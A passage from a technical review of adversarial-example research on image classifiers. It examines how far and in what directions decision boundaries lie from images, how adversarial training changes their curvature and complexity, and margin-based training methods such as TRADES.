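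On four real networks, two of them trained on ImageNet, the average measured distances were within 1 per cent of the prediction with a quarter of the dimensions, and 4 to 10 per cent above it with a hundredth of the dimensions.

These measurements are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. A random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions almost never contains the nearest boundary point. If that point belonged to a small pocket, the subspace would usually miss the pocket, and the distance to the boundary within the subspace would have little to do with the margin. The measured distances instead follow the margin closely, as they would if the nearest point were on a large, nearly flat part of the boundary.

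The proof for curved boundaries requires that the boundary bend very gently. When the perturbation is confined to a subspace with a hundredth of the input dimensions, a ball with a radius at least 500 times the margin must fit against the boundary on either side. Fawzi and colleagues could not check this directly in thousands of dimensions, so they relied on two-dimensional cross-sections. In these, the boundary looked almost flat except where the boundaries of several classes met.

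### Fifty directions around each image

A random subspace gives typical distances to the boundary, but an attacker wants the directions in which the boundary is closest. Paiton and colleagues searched for these directions one at a time, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They compared two networks with the same 50-layer architecture, one with standard training and one trained on images adversarially changed by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 distance. Both labelled all 100 images correctly.

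For each image, Paiton and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the shortest change that altered the label. They then searched for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on. They included perpendicularity and the pixel limits as constraints in the optimisation problem, so they didn't need clipping. The search found 50 mutually perpendicular directions for every image in both networks.

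At a length of 0.5 along the first direction, they report an accuracy of 0 per cent for the standard network and 65.4 per cent for the adversarially trained one. These figures match each network's accuracy on the full test set multiplied by the share of the 100 images that keep their label. For the adversarially trained network, 90.83 per cent multiplied by 72 per cent is 65.4 per cent. The table converts these results back to numbers of images.

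| ℓ2 length of change | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the standard network, a change of 0.25 crosses the boundary for 98 images in the first direction and for 89 in the tenth. Distances to the boundary are much larger in the adversarially trained network, and they also rise with each new direction. In both networks, the increase is steepest over the first few directions.

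To check whether the 50 close boundary points were connected or lay in separate pockets, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the perpendicular directions and used a binary search to find the boundary along each. These distances also grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions to the subspace. The boundary was only occasionally much farther away between the perpendicular directions than along them. This is the study's best evidence that the close points belong to one continuous stretch of boundary.

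However, they counted a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image. In some subspaces, this left as few as 40 per cent of the sampled directions for the standard network and 60 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Along the other directions, a pixel value would have gone out of range before the search reached a boundary. The smooth growth therefore describes the parts of each subspace where the boundary is fairly close, and may not hold in the rest.

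Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results refute the pocket hypothesis. The results do contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated, especially when combined with the results for random subspaces. But Szegedy and colleagues were right that random sampling rarely finds such examples. A random change to a CIFAR-10 image has only about 13 per cent of its length in any given 50-dimensional subspace (√(50/3072) ≈ 0.13), so it would have to be roughly eight times as long as a change confined to that subspace to have the same effect there.

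The results don't fit a purely linear network either. With ten classes, a linear classifier has at most nine flat boundaries around an image, one for each rival class. An exact search of this kind would find at most nine directions, because any change perpendicular to all nine would not change the differences between scores. The search found 50, so the boundary bends, or the search was inexact and later directions still contained part of each gradient. Both are probably true to some extent, since Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in these subspaces.

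The search stopped at 50 directions to limit computing time, leaving 3,022 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions unexplored, so 50 is only a minimum for the number of close directions. The distances might keep rising slowly for hundreds more directions or rise sharply soon after the fiftieth. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95 per cent of the digits. Paiton and colleagues think this is because most MNIST pixels are close to the limits of their range, which leaves the optimiser little room to change them.

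Changes along the later directions may also alter the true label. For the adversarially trained network, the changes became visible at about the twentieth direction, while for the standard network they were still hard to see at the fiftieth. Length alone is a poor guide to whether a changed image still shows the same object. In one example, a change of length 1.12 in the eleventh direction made a ship look like a car at first glance, while in another, a slightly longer change in the first direction left a horse clearly recognisable.

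### Which classes are nearby

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions. They summarised the results with entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and increases as the directions spread more evenly over several classes. With adversarial training, entropy rose for all of the ten classes except birds and ships. For deer, it went from 1.41 to 1.98.

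They interpret this as a weaker link between how close classes are and how similar they are in meaning. In a standard network, the classes nearest to a picture of a deer are more likely to be a few similar animals, whereas after adversarial training they are more mixed. The effect was smaller in a larger network, where entropy rose for only six classes and fell for cats, which had shown one of the largest increases in the smaller network. This finding rests on only ten images per class, so it is much less certain than the difference in distances, which appeared in both architectures.

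### Coarse patterns and fine detail

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, studied which kinds of change to an image move it to the decision boundary. They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe fine detail. They measured the margin in a narrow band of frequencies by letting an attack change only that band.

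Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a version of DeepFool and said that slower attacks generally find very similar changes. Because DeepFool can overestimate distances, large differences between frequencies are more reliable here than the exact size of the gains from adversarial training.

In standard networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were about the same at all frequencies. Random directions would have hidden this pattern, because each one mixes all the frequencies.

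To test whether the pattern came from the design of convolutional networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one. The architecture was the same, so the change must have come from the data.

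A second test used CIFAR-10 images blurred by keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 frequencies in each colour channel. A network trained on these images had much larger margins at high frequencies than one trained on the originals, yet its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 percentage points lower. Training an ordinary network on blurred images for a few more epochs had the same effect on its margins. Without this extra training, the ordinary network labelled only 27 per cent of blurred test images correctly, because it relied on fine detail and removing that detail moved many images across its boundary.

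Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks place boundaries close to images only in directions that help separate the classes in the training data. A small artificial dataset supports this. Only one of its 100 dimensions differed between the two classes, and the rest contained random noise. The median distance to the trained network's boundary was 2.5 along the useful dimension and 102 within a subspace of three random dimensions perpendicular to it. These experiments are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because they change the data and then observe the boundary.

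Adversarial training enlarged the margins at all frequencies, most of all at high ones. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were already largest at high frequencies before adversarial training. On ImageNet, the standard network's high-frequency margins were already far larger than the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10, where the margins had been fairly even across frequencies, adversarial training made them differ by frequency.

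This is hard to explain from Mądry and colleagues' drawing, in which the boundary bends just enough to avoid the balls. It is even more surprising because the training attacks on CIFAR-10 made almost all their changes at low frequencies, yet the boundary moved most in directions the attacks hardly used. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the attacks hide some useful image features from the network, which then stops using them and loses the nearby boundaries that depended on them.

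Two further experiments make this plausible. The first used another artificial dataset, in which one direction separated the classes by a small gap and another contained a much larger alternating pattern of the two classes. When the gap was below 0.2, the network almost ignored that direction and followed the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, it suddenly switched to the gap and stopped using the alternating pattern. A slight shift of the training points in one direction therefore moved the boundary a long way in another.

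In another experiment, a trained CIFAR-10 network continued training with 100 of its training images replaced by their adversarial versions. The boundary moved much farther away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack. It changed far less around 1,000 other training images, and test accuracy remained at 90 per cent.

### How far past the boundary attacks go

Minimum-norm examples lie on the boundary or a tiny distance beyond it. PGD examples often lie much farther beyond it, because the loss usually keeps rising after the label has changed and the attack therefore tends to use all the distance ε allows.

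In the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of +1 or −1, an image with a score of 12 is about one brightness level from the boundary. A minimum-norm attack stops at the boundary, where the score is zero, while PGD with ε = 8/255 moves every pixel value by eight levels and reaches a score of about −84. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, it gives the wrong class a probability of 0.5 at the boundary and almost exactly 1 at the PGD example.

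Early one-step attacks produced similarly confident mistakes. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues' attack fooled a network on 89.4 per cent of digits, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. Training on such examples reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent, but the average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4 per cent.

Going well past the boundary also helps an attack transfer to other networks. Tramèr and colleagues studied attacks of length 5 on an MNIST network and found the boundary at an average distance of 1.64 in the direction of the attack. A second network's boundary in the same direction was only 0.32 nearer or farther on average, or 0.63 if that network had adversarial training. An attack of length 2.3 or so, less than half the length used, would therefore typically have fooled both networks.

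Later measurements on PGD-trained networks, including exact ones by Carlini and colleagues, show that adversarial training can move the boundary much farther than Tramèr and colleagues found. They tested one small MNIST network before PGD training became common, and took their result as a sign that adversarial training hardly moves the boundary.

A longer step can pass through the wrong region instead of ending deeper inside it, as happened in Kim and colleagues' collapsed networks.

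### Detecting examples by their surroundings

Small random changes should often restore the correct label of an adversarial example that lies just past the boundary. Cao and Gong's 2017 defence relies on this by sampling points from a small cube around the input and returning their most common label. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) tested the defence with 100 points per image. On minimum-norm examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, the defence gave the correct label for 95 per cent of MNIST digits and 71 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, while the undefended networks got none right.

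They then designed an attack that moves images a little further past the decision boundary. It looks for the shortest change that fools the network on both the altered image and 19 copies of it, each shifted in a different random direction. The defence correctly classified only 1 per cent of these examples on MNIST and 5 per cent on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 length of the change rose from about 0.18 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and roughly doubled on MNIST. For a CIFAR-10 network with PGD training, the length rose only from about 0.83 to 0.89, and the defence's accuracy fell from 79 to 5 per cent.

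He and colleagues next moved from each image along random directions, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,568 for MNIST, until the label changed, and recorded the distance and the new class. Around minimum-norm examples, the boundary was very close in most directions, and the class beyond it was nearly always the original one. Around unaltered images, the boundary was farther away and the classes beyond it were more varied. The deeper examples fell in between, and on MNIST no single cut-off on the minimum or median distance could separate them from unaltered digits.

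If the boundary were flat, only about half of the random directions from a point just past it would lead back to the original class. The higher share suggests that the boundary curves around the example on all sides, though the curve can be slight. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step of length 10 typically moves only about 0.2 towards or away from the boundary, so most random steps will cross back if the boundary curves by somewhat more than that over the length of the step.

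Paiton and colleagues object that He and colleagues clipped the MNIST images after moving them, so the directions of movement were not truly perpendicular and did not cover the space evenly. This weakens any claim about the whole neighbourhood of a digit, but it affects the comparison between unaltered and adversarial images less, since both went through the same procedure.

Finally, He and colleagues trained a small network to detect adversarial examples from the sorted distances and the mix of neighbouring classes. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples the network missed when trained only on minimum-norm examples.

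| Images and training of the classifier | Minimum-norm examples missed (%) | Deeper examples missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.0 | 74.1 |
| MNIST, PGD | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3.2 | 56.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 2.4 | 51.8 |

The detector had learned to recognise examples very close to the boundary, so it missed many of the deeper ones. Training it on deeper examples reduced the share it missed to between 1 and 15 per cent, but it then wrongly flagged 4 to 10 per cent of unaltered images.

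Examples from the fast gradient sign method were even harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained specifically on them missed 33 per cent and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of unaltered images. In a small test on ImageNet, where the method's changes were almost 60 times as large as the minimum-norm ones, the detector missed 41 per cent of the examples and wrongly flagged 39 per cent of unaltered images, which is not much better than guessing.

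A detector can't flag every input with a small margin, because unaltered images have small margins too. In Paiton and colleagues' standard network, 98 of the 100 original images were within 0.25 of the boundary. Measuring distances in random directions avoids this problem, but an attacker can choose an example that is farther from the boundary in those directions. None of the attacks that He and colleagues tested targeted the detector itself, and the researchers left open whether an attacker could evade it by closely imitating the surroundings of an ordinary image. Their method was also slow, taking around 70 seconds per unaltered CIFAR-10 image on the PGD-trained network.

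## Whether a robust boundary is more complicated or flatter

Mądry and colleagues drew a robust boundary as a winding curve and wrote that it can be "significantly more complicated" than one that only separates the data points. Researchers who measured curvature found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter. The two claims rest on different quantities, although they seem to conflict. The evidence for complexity concerns how many weights a network needs and how many flat pieces its boundary must have, while the curvature measurements concern how sharply the boundary bends close to individual images.

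### Network size

Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer, and kept doubling its size. Even small networks could become accurate with standard training, but PGD training at ε = 0.3 made them give every digit the same label. The adversarial loss fell as the networks grew.

The min-max objective explains why a small network might learn to make the same prediction for every image. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every image, and no attack can raise it. A network that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.01 under attack has a loss of about 4.6 on that image. If this happens on more than half of the images, its average loss exceeds 2.30 even if it is perfect on the rest, so the constant prediction is the better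 solution to the objective.

When Mądry and colleagues made the layers of their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, accuracy improved more on unaltered images than on adversarial ones. It rose from 79.4 to 87.3 per cent on unaltered images and from 43.7 to 45.8 per cent against 20-step PGD, according to the figures that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) reprint in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*.

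A network can also collapse to one class for reasons other than its size. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial data in which the two classes alternate along each coordinate, in five slabs along some coordinates and seven along others. When ε was smaller than the margin of the five-slab coordinates, adversarially trained networks relied only on those coordinates. When ε was larger, a robust classifier had to combine both kinds of coordinate, but adversarial training produced classifiers with 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. These networks were 2,000 units wide and could probably have represented a robust classifier, so training seems to have failed to find one.

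### Tasks that need a complex robust classifier

Training experiments can't prove that no small robust network exists. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) takes a mathematical approach and constructs tasks that a simple classifier can solve accurately but only a more complex one can solve robustly.

In one task, the label and every pixel are either +1 or −1, and each pixel independently matches the label with probability 0.51. With 100,000 pixels, their sum is on average 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so a linear classifier that adds them up is almost always right. But an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000.

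Using fewer pixels doesn't make the linear classifier robust. If it uses a single pixel, the attacker can't change that pixel's sign, but the classifier is right only 51 per cent of the time. If it adds three pixels, its accuracy rises to 51.5 per cent, but it withstands the attack only when all three match the label, which happens 13 per cent of the time. A classifier that rounds every pixel back to +1 or −1 before adding them undoes the attack completely. The pixel thresholds in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network work in much the same way.

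Rounding is a small addition to a linear classifier, so Nakkiran also constructed a task with an exponential gap. The label is g(z), where z is a string of n bits and g is so irregular that any program needs exponentially many steps to predict it noticeably better than by guessing. The input consists of z and one extra number, which is ε if the label is 1 and zero otherwise. A classifier that reads the extra number is always right, but an attacker can erase that number with a change of ε, so a robust classifier has to compute g.

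Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but notes that g only needs to be too hard for networks of the size in use. The constructions prove that robustness can require a more complex classifier. Whether photographs resemble these tasks has to be tested empirically.

### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of distance. A classifier whose scores have a small Lipschitz constant has a large guaranteed margin wherever its top class leads clearly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant for functions that fit noisy labels. If a function with p parameters fits n labels in d dimensions so closely that its mean squared error is η below the noise variance, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

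Lipschitz constant ≥ η √(nd/p).

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but the bound is then of order √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. Reducing the bound to order 1 requires the number of parameters, p, to be of order nd, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and many other high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost every random input, with typical deviations of order L/√d. To fit noise, the function must correlate with it, and a fixed function does so by chance with probability roughly exp(−η²nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ distinct functions, again ignoring logarithms, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about η²nd/L². Rearranging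 this gives the law.

The constants are too loose to determine how many weights a CIFAR-10 network needs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives an explicit version of the law with a factor of 1/512, but it applies only if nη² is at least 4,096 ln(16/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, η must be at least 0.69, although labels between −1 and 1 can't have a noise variance above 1. The law also concerns fitting noise, but most image labels are reliable.

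Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) later extended the law to data without isoperimetry in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. Bubeck and Sellke had limited the size of the weights, and showed that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with unlimited weights, up to a logarithmic factor. These networks need on the order of one unit per data point to fit the data smoothly.

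A bound on how steep the scores are doesn't by itself limit the margin, since doubling every score doubles the Lipschitz constant without moving the boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) addresses this with a version for classifiers, proving that a classifier with far fewer than nd parameters can't combine low training error with stable predictions, so either its scores are steep or its confidence is weak.

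These results support Mądry and colleagues' claim about the number of weights, but they don't imply a more winding boundary. In the law of robustness, the extra weights make the function smoother.

### Counting flat pieces

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, used real images to test the idea behind Mądry and colleagues' drawing. They defined complexity as the number of flat pieces in a boundary. They couldn't count the pieces for a whole dataset, so they examined small groups, each with one training image and its d nearest training images from another class. A single flat boundary can separate each group's d + 1 points by class unless some are exactly aligned.

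The convex hull of the neighbours is the smallest convex shape that contains them. If the central image moves into the hull, no single flat boundary can separate it from its neighbours. Suppose the neighbours are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the image is at (0, 0.5). The image is 0.5 from the hull, which is the line segment between the neighbours, and 1.12 from each neighbour. Balls of radius 0.52 around the three points don't overlap, but the image's ball crosses the hull, so a boundary that separates it from the neighbours' balls has to bend.

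Kienitz and colleagues found the smallest distance from any image to such a hull. They compared it with half the smallest distance between images of different classes, which is the radius at which balls around them begin to overlap. The point of a hull nearest to an image is a critical point if its distance from the image is less than this radius. All distances are in ℓ2.

| Images | Radius at which balls overlap | Smallest distance to a hull | Critical points |
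|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 | 2,501 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 | 132 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 | 0 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 | 0 |

They draw no firm conclusion about MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. However, their test is more cautious than necessary because they move only the central image. If the neighbours also have balls around them, a single flat boundary fails once the radius exceeds half the distance to the hull. By this criterion, all four datasets contain groups that need a bent boundary before any balls overlap. The bend becomes necessary at a radius of 0.83 for MNIST and 0.29 for CIFAR-10. The usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

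Kienitz and colleagues took 13 published robust CIFAR-10 networks and also trained the same architectures without robust training. They tested both versions on the 132 critical points. If a network gives a critical point the label of the original image and also labels the neighbours correctly, its boundary must bend there. In the four pairs shown in the main text, the robust networks kept the original label at 79 to 94 per cent of the points, compared with 50 to 62 per cent for the standard networks.

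They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries. The evidence is fairly limited, because even the largest difference, 94 against 50 per cent, amounts to 58 critical points. All the critical points are close to training images, so a larger margin alone would make a network keep the original label more often. The standard networks' boundaries also bend at half or more of the points. The result shows that robust boundaries bend at more of these points, but not how many pieces the boundaries have.

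It is also unclear whether a good classifier should bend its boundary there. Most critical points look like heavily blurred versions of the original, with no recognisable object. Kienitz and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 training set plus a larger set of about 26,600 such points, labelled like the original images. The network correctly classified 60 per cent of images with Gaussian noise, compared with 52 per cent without the added points, but it was less accurate on clean test images.

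### Principal curvature

The curvature of a curve at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. A boundary in many dimensions can bend differently in each direction. Its principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the perpendicular to the boundary turns as one moves along it. The corresponding directions are at right angles to one another and include those in which the boundary bends most sharply. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each smooth point. They are all zero on a flat boundary and all 1/r on a sphere of radius r.

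For the parabola x₂ = 1 − x₁² that DeepFool failed on, the curvature at (0, 1) is 2, so the radius of curvature is 0.5. The parabola curves more sharply there than the circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, so it passes inside that circle, and other boundary points are closer to the origin than (0, 1) is. The nearest points are (±0.707, 0.5), where the radius of curvature is 2.6 and the distance from the origin is only 0.87.

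Curvature depends on scale. A spherical boundary of radius 0.1 around an image has a curvature of 10. If the sphere expands to a radius of 0.5, its curvature falls to 2, although its shape is the same. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from images, so some flattening could be a by-product of the larger distance. Multiplying each curvature by the distance from the image to the boundary would remove this effect.

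### Curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues further trained standard networks on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Two-dimensional cross-sections showed a flatter and more distant boundary afterwards. They also computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixel values, at 100 test images and found that the curvature of the loss had fallen sharply.

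The curvature of the loss is different from the curvature of the boundary. If a two-class classifier's score is k times the distance from a flat boundary, the second derivative of its cross-entropy loss at the boundary is k²/4, which is 0.25 for k = 1 and 25 for k = 10. Making the scores ten times steeper therefore increases the curvature of the loss a hundredfold while the boundary stays flat.

The loss is still relevant to the margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate it near an image by a quadratic function. If G is the length of the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and c the rise in loss needed to change the label, the ℓ2 margin is at least

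(G/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1).

With G = c = 1, this bound is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν = 4, and 0.33 when ν = 12. The upper bound has the same form, with G replaced by the gradient's component along the most curved direction, so the two bounds are equal when the gradient points that way. The average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards.

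Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, while under this formula, a more linear loss makes a network more robust. The two views are compatible because a steep linear function reaches its boundary within a short distance, and upward curvature in the loss makes that distance even shorter.

Less curvature also makes simple attacks nearly as effective as elaborate ones. At ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network's accuracy was 38.0 per cent against FGSM and 0.2 per cent against 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0 per cent against FGSM and 56.9 per cent against PGD.

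To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to reduce it directly. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

to the ordinary loss L, where z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient and h is a short distance. The penalty is large if the gradient changes quickly in that direction. It takes only two gradient computations with respect to the image, and the networks never train on adversarial examples. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were as follows, in per cent.

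| Training | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, PGD | Wide ResNet, unaltered | Wide ResNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2 | 36.3 | 83.1 | 41.4 |
| PGD training | 79.4 | 43.7 | 87.3 | 45.8 |

The penalty produced most of the robustness of PGD training. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain this, since the wide network's accuracy was 41.1 per cent against 100-step PGD and 44.5 per cent against a gradient-free attack. The experiment is better evidence of a causal link than the fall in curvature alone, though the penalty acts on the loss and may change more than the shape of the boundary. Other defences also reduce curvature. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives the example of randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's decisions over noisy copies of an image, and suggests that flatness is a general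 property of robust models.

### Curvature of the boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary itself. They defined the boundary as the set of inputs where the scores of two classes are equal, expressed one input coordinate as a function of all the others, and computed the principal curvatures from that function's derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and they therefore trained networks with a smooth activation function.

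They argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, and they tested them on spheres, where the true curvature is known. In ten dimensions with a radius of 1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had an average error of about 150, while their own was accurate to about 15 decimal places. A 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues had an error of 0.1. In every test, its error equals the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, which is the error that one extra zero among otherwise correct values would produce. That error is negligible in 3,072 dimensions, so correcting this formula matters much less than correcting the one from the thesis.

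Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature at ten points for each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images and found that the adversarially trained network's boundary was flatter than the standard network's. It was also flatter at points between pairs of test images, but the difference was larger close to the images. In both networks, the boundary curved more within the subspaces of nearby adversarial directions than within random subspaces. The difference between the networks was also smaller in the random subspaces. They found similar results with a larger architecture, but tested it on only ten images.

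This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training flattens the boundary. But Paiton and colleagues compare the curvatures without adjusting for the larger margins, so their comparison doesn't establish how much the boundary's shape changed apart from its distance to the data.

### Attackers who see only labels

A flatter boundary can help an attacker who sees only the label a network returns. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by trial and error, then sends slightly altered images to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This estimate is more accurate if the boundary is flat.

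*Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) compared such attacks on 300 ImageNet images. The GeoDA and HSJA attacks needed changes of about the same size to fool a standard network. On an adversarially trained network, GeoDA, which assumes a nearly flat boundary, needed much smaller changes than HSJA for the same number of queries.

Adversarial training still made every attack harder. With full access to the network, DeepFool's average ℓ2 change rose from 0.209 to 3.618, a factor of 17, although its median number of steps fell from four to two. The factor was smaller for label-only attacks and grew with the number of queries. With few queries, an attack finds changes far longer than necessary even on the standard network, which lowers the factor, so this pattern doesn't have to be due to flatness.

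### Flat pieces, and more of them

A boundary can be flat near each data point and still have many pieces overall. Nakkiran's rounding task is an example. With three pixels, a classifier that simply adds them has one flat boundary, the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0. A classifier that rounds each pixel before adding changes its answer only where one pixel crosses zero while the other two have opposite signs. Its boundary consists of six quarter-planes that meet at right angles. With 11 pixels, its boundary has 2,772 flat pieces.

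Both boundaries have zero curvature away from their edges, so measuring curvature at random boundary points would show no difference between them. But rounding increases the ℓ∞ margin of the input (1, 1, −1) from 1/3 to 1, and the more robust boundary is more complicated under Kienitz and colleagues' definition.

So the claims are compatible in principle. For real networks, each study covers only part of the question.

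| Study | Quantity measured | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Accuracy and loss at different network sizes | Whole datasets |
| Kienitz and colleagues | Labels at points that require a bend | 132 points near CIFAR-10 training images |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Curvature of the loss | 100 test images |
| Paiton and colleagues | Curvature of the boundary, and the classes beyond it | Boundary points around 50 and 100 test images |

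None of these studies measures both the curvature and the number of pieces of the same boundary. Paiton and colleagues come closest by measuring curvature and the variety of nearby classes, since each rival class has its own piece of the boundary around an image. Adversarial training made the nearby classes more varied, especially in the smaller of their two architectures, and made the boundary flatter. This fits the idea that a robust boundary has more pieces and that they are flatter, but a piece that borders a single rival class can itself have many bends.

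They also found less curvature between pairs of test images after adversarial training, whereas we might expect more if the training merely pushed the bends away from the data. However, as the rounding example shows, a sample of points can easily miss sharp edges that occupy very little of the boundary.

### The size of the boundary

Burfitt and colleagues propose measuring the boundary's volume within a whole region. In n dimensions this volume is (n − 1)-dimensional, so it is a length in two dimensions and an area in three. A boundary that folds back and forth has more volume in a given region than one that passes straight through.

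Burfitt and colleagues use a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For a small distance ε, the points within ε of a smooth boundary fill a volume of about 2ε times that of the boundary. The share of random points that fall within ε of the boundary can therefore be used to estimate its size. In a unit square with ε = 0.001, 0.2 per cent of points would fall within ε of a straight line of length 1, and about 0.6 per cent within ε of a zigzag of length 3. The researchers used 100,000 random points and counted a point if a one-step attack of size ε changed its label.

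They report two versions of the measure. One samples cubes around training images. The other finds boundary points on straight lines between images of different classes, then samples cubes around those points. They trained ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

In convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the boundary's volume near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Its volume between classes generally rose with dropout, though the CIFAR-10 results were noisy. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern across datasets. So even in standard networks, the boundary's volume can shrink in one region while it grows in another.

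Burfitt and colleagues didn't study any adversarially trained networks, so their results don't directly test Mądry and colleagues' claim. The measure between classes would be the best one for testing it on such networks. Near the training images, the measured volume would fall simply because adversarial training pushes the boundary out of the sampled cubes. The test would also need a stronger attack than the one-step method, which can miss nearby boundaries in some adversarially trained networks.

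A larger volume wouldn't show whether the boundary had many flat pieces or a few strongly curved ones, since a zigzag and a smooth wave can have the same length. Weyl's full formula has further terms in ε that depend on curvature. Around the MNIST training images, the number of points near the boundary grew faster than in proportion to ε, which Burfitt and colleagues attribute to curvature. They suggest that measurements over a range of distances could eventually be used to estimate the boundary's curvature as well as its volume.

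## Training methods that act on the margin

PGD training moves the boundary only indirectly, by lowering a loss. If robustness depends on the distance to the boundary, a method that increases this distance directly should do at least as well. Several groups have tried this. On CIFAR-10, the best of their methods gain one or two percentage points of accuracy over PGD training under AutoAttack, while others that looked better in their first tests do worse than PGD training under this attack.

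### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's failures into two kinds. (This is not the Zhang group that designed the blind-spot attack.) The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it labels correctly although the boundary lies within ε. An attacker succeeds in both cases and in no others, so

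robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Both errors are counts, so they have no useful gradient, and training needs a smooth substitute. Suppose there are two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of a score f(x) gives the predicted label. Let φ be a decreasing loss that is at least 1 when its input is zero or negative, such as log₂(1 + e^(−a)). If the label is wrong, y·f(x) is zero or negative and φ(y·f(x)) is at least 1, so the average of φ is at least the natural error. Similarly, the boundary passes within ε of x exactly when the ball contains a point x′ for which f(x)·f(x′) is zero or negative. The method, TRADES, therefore minimises

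E[ φ(y·f(x)) + max over x′ in the ball of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ].

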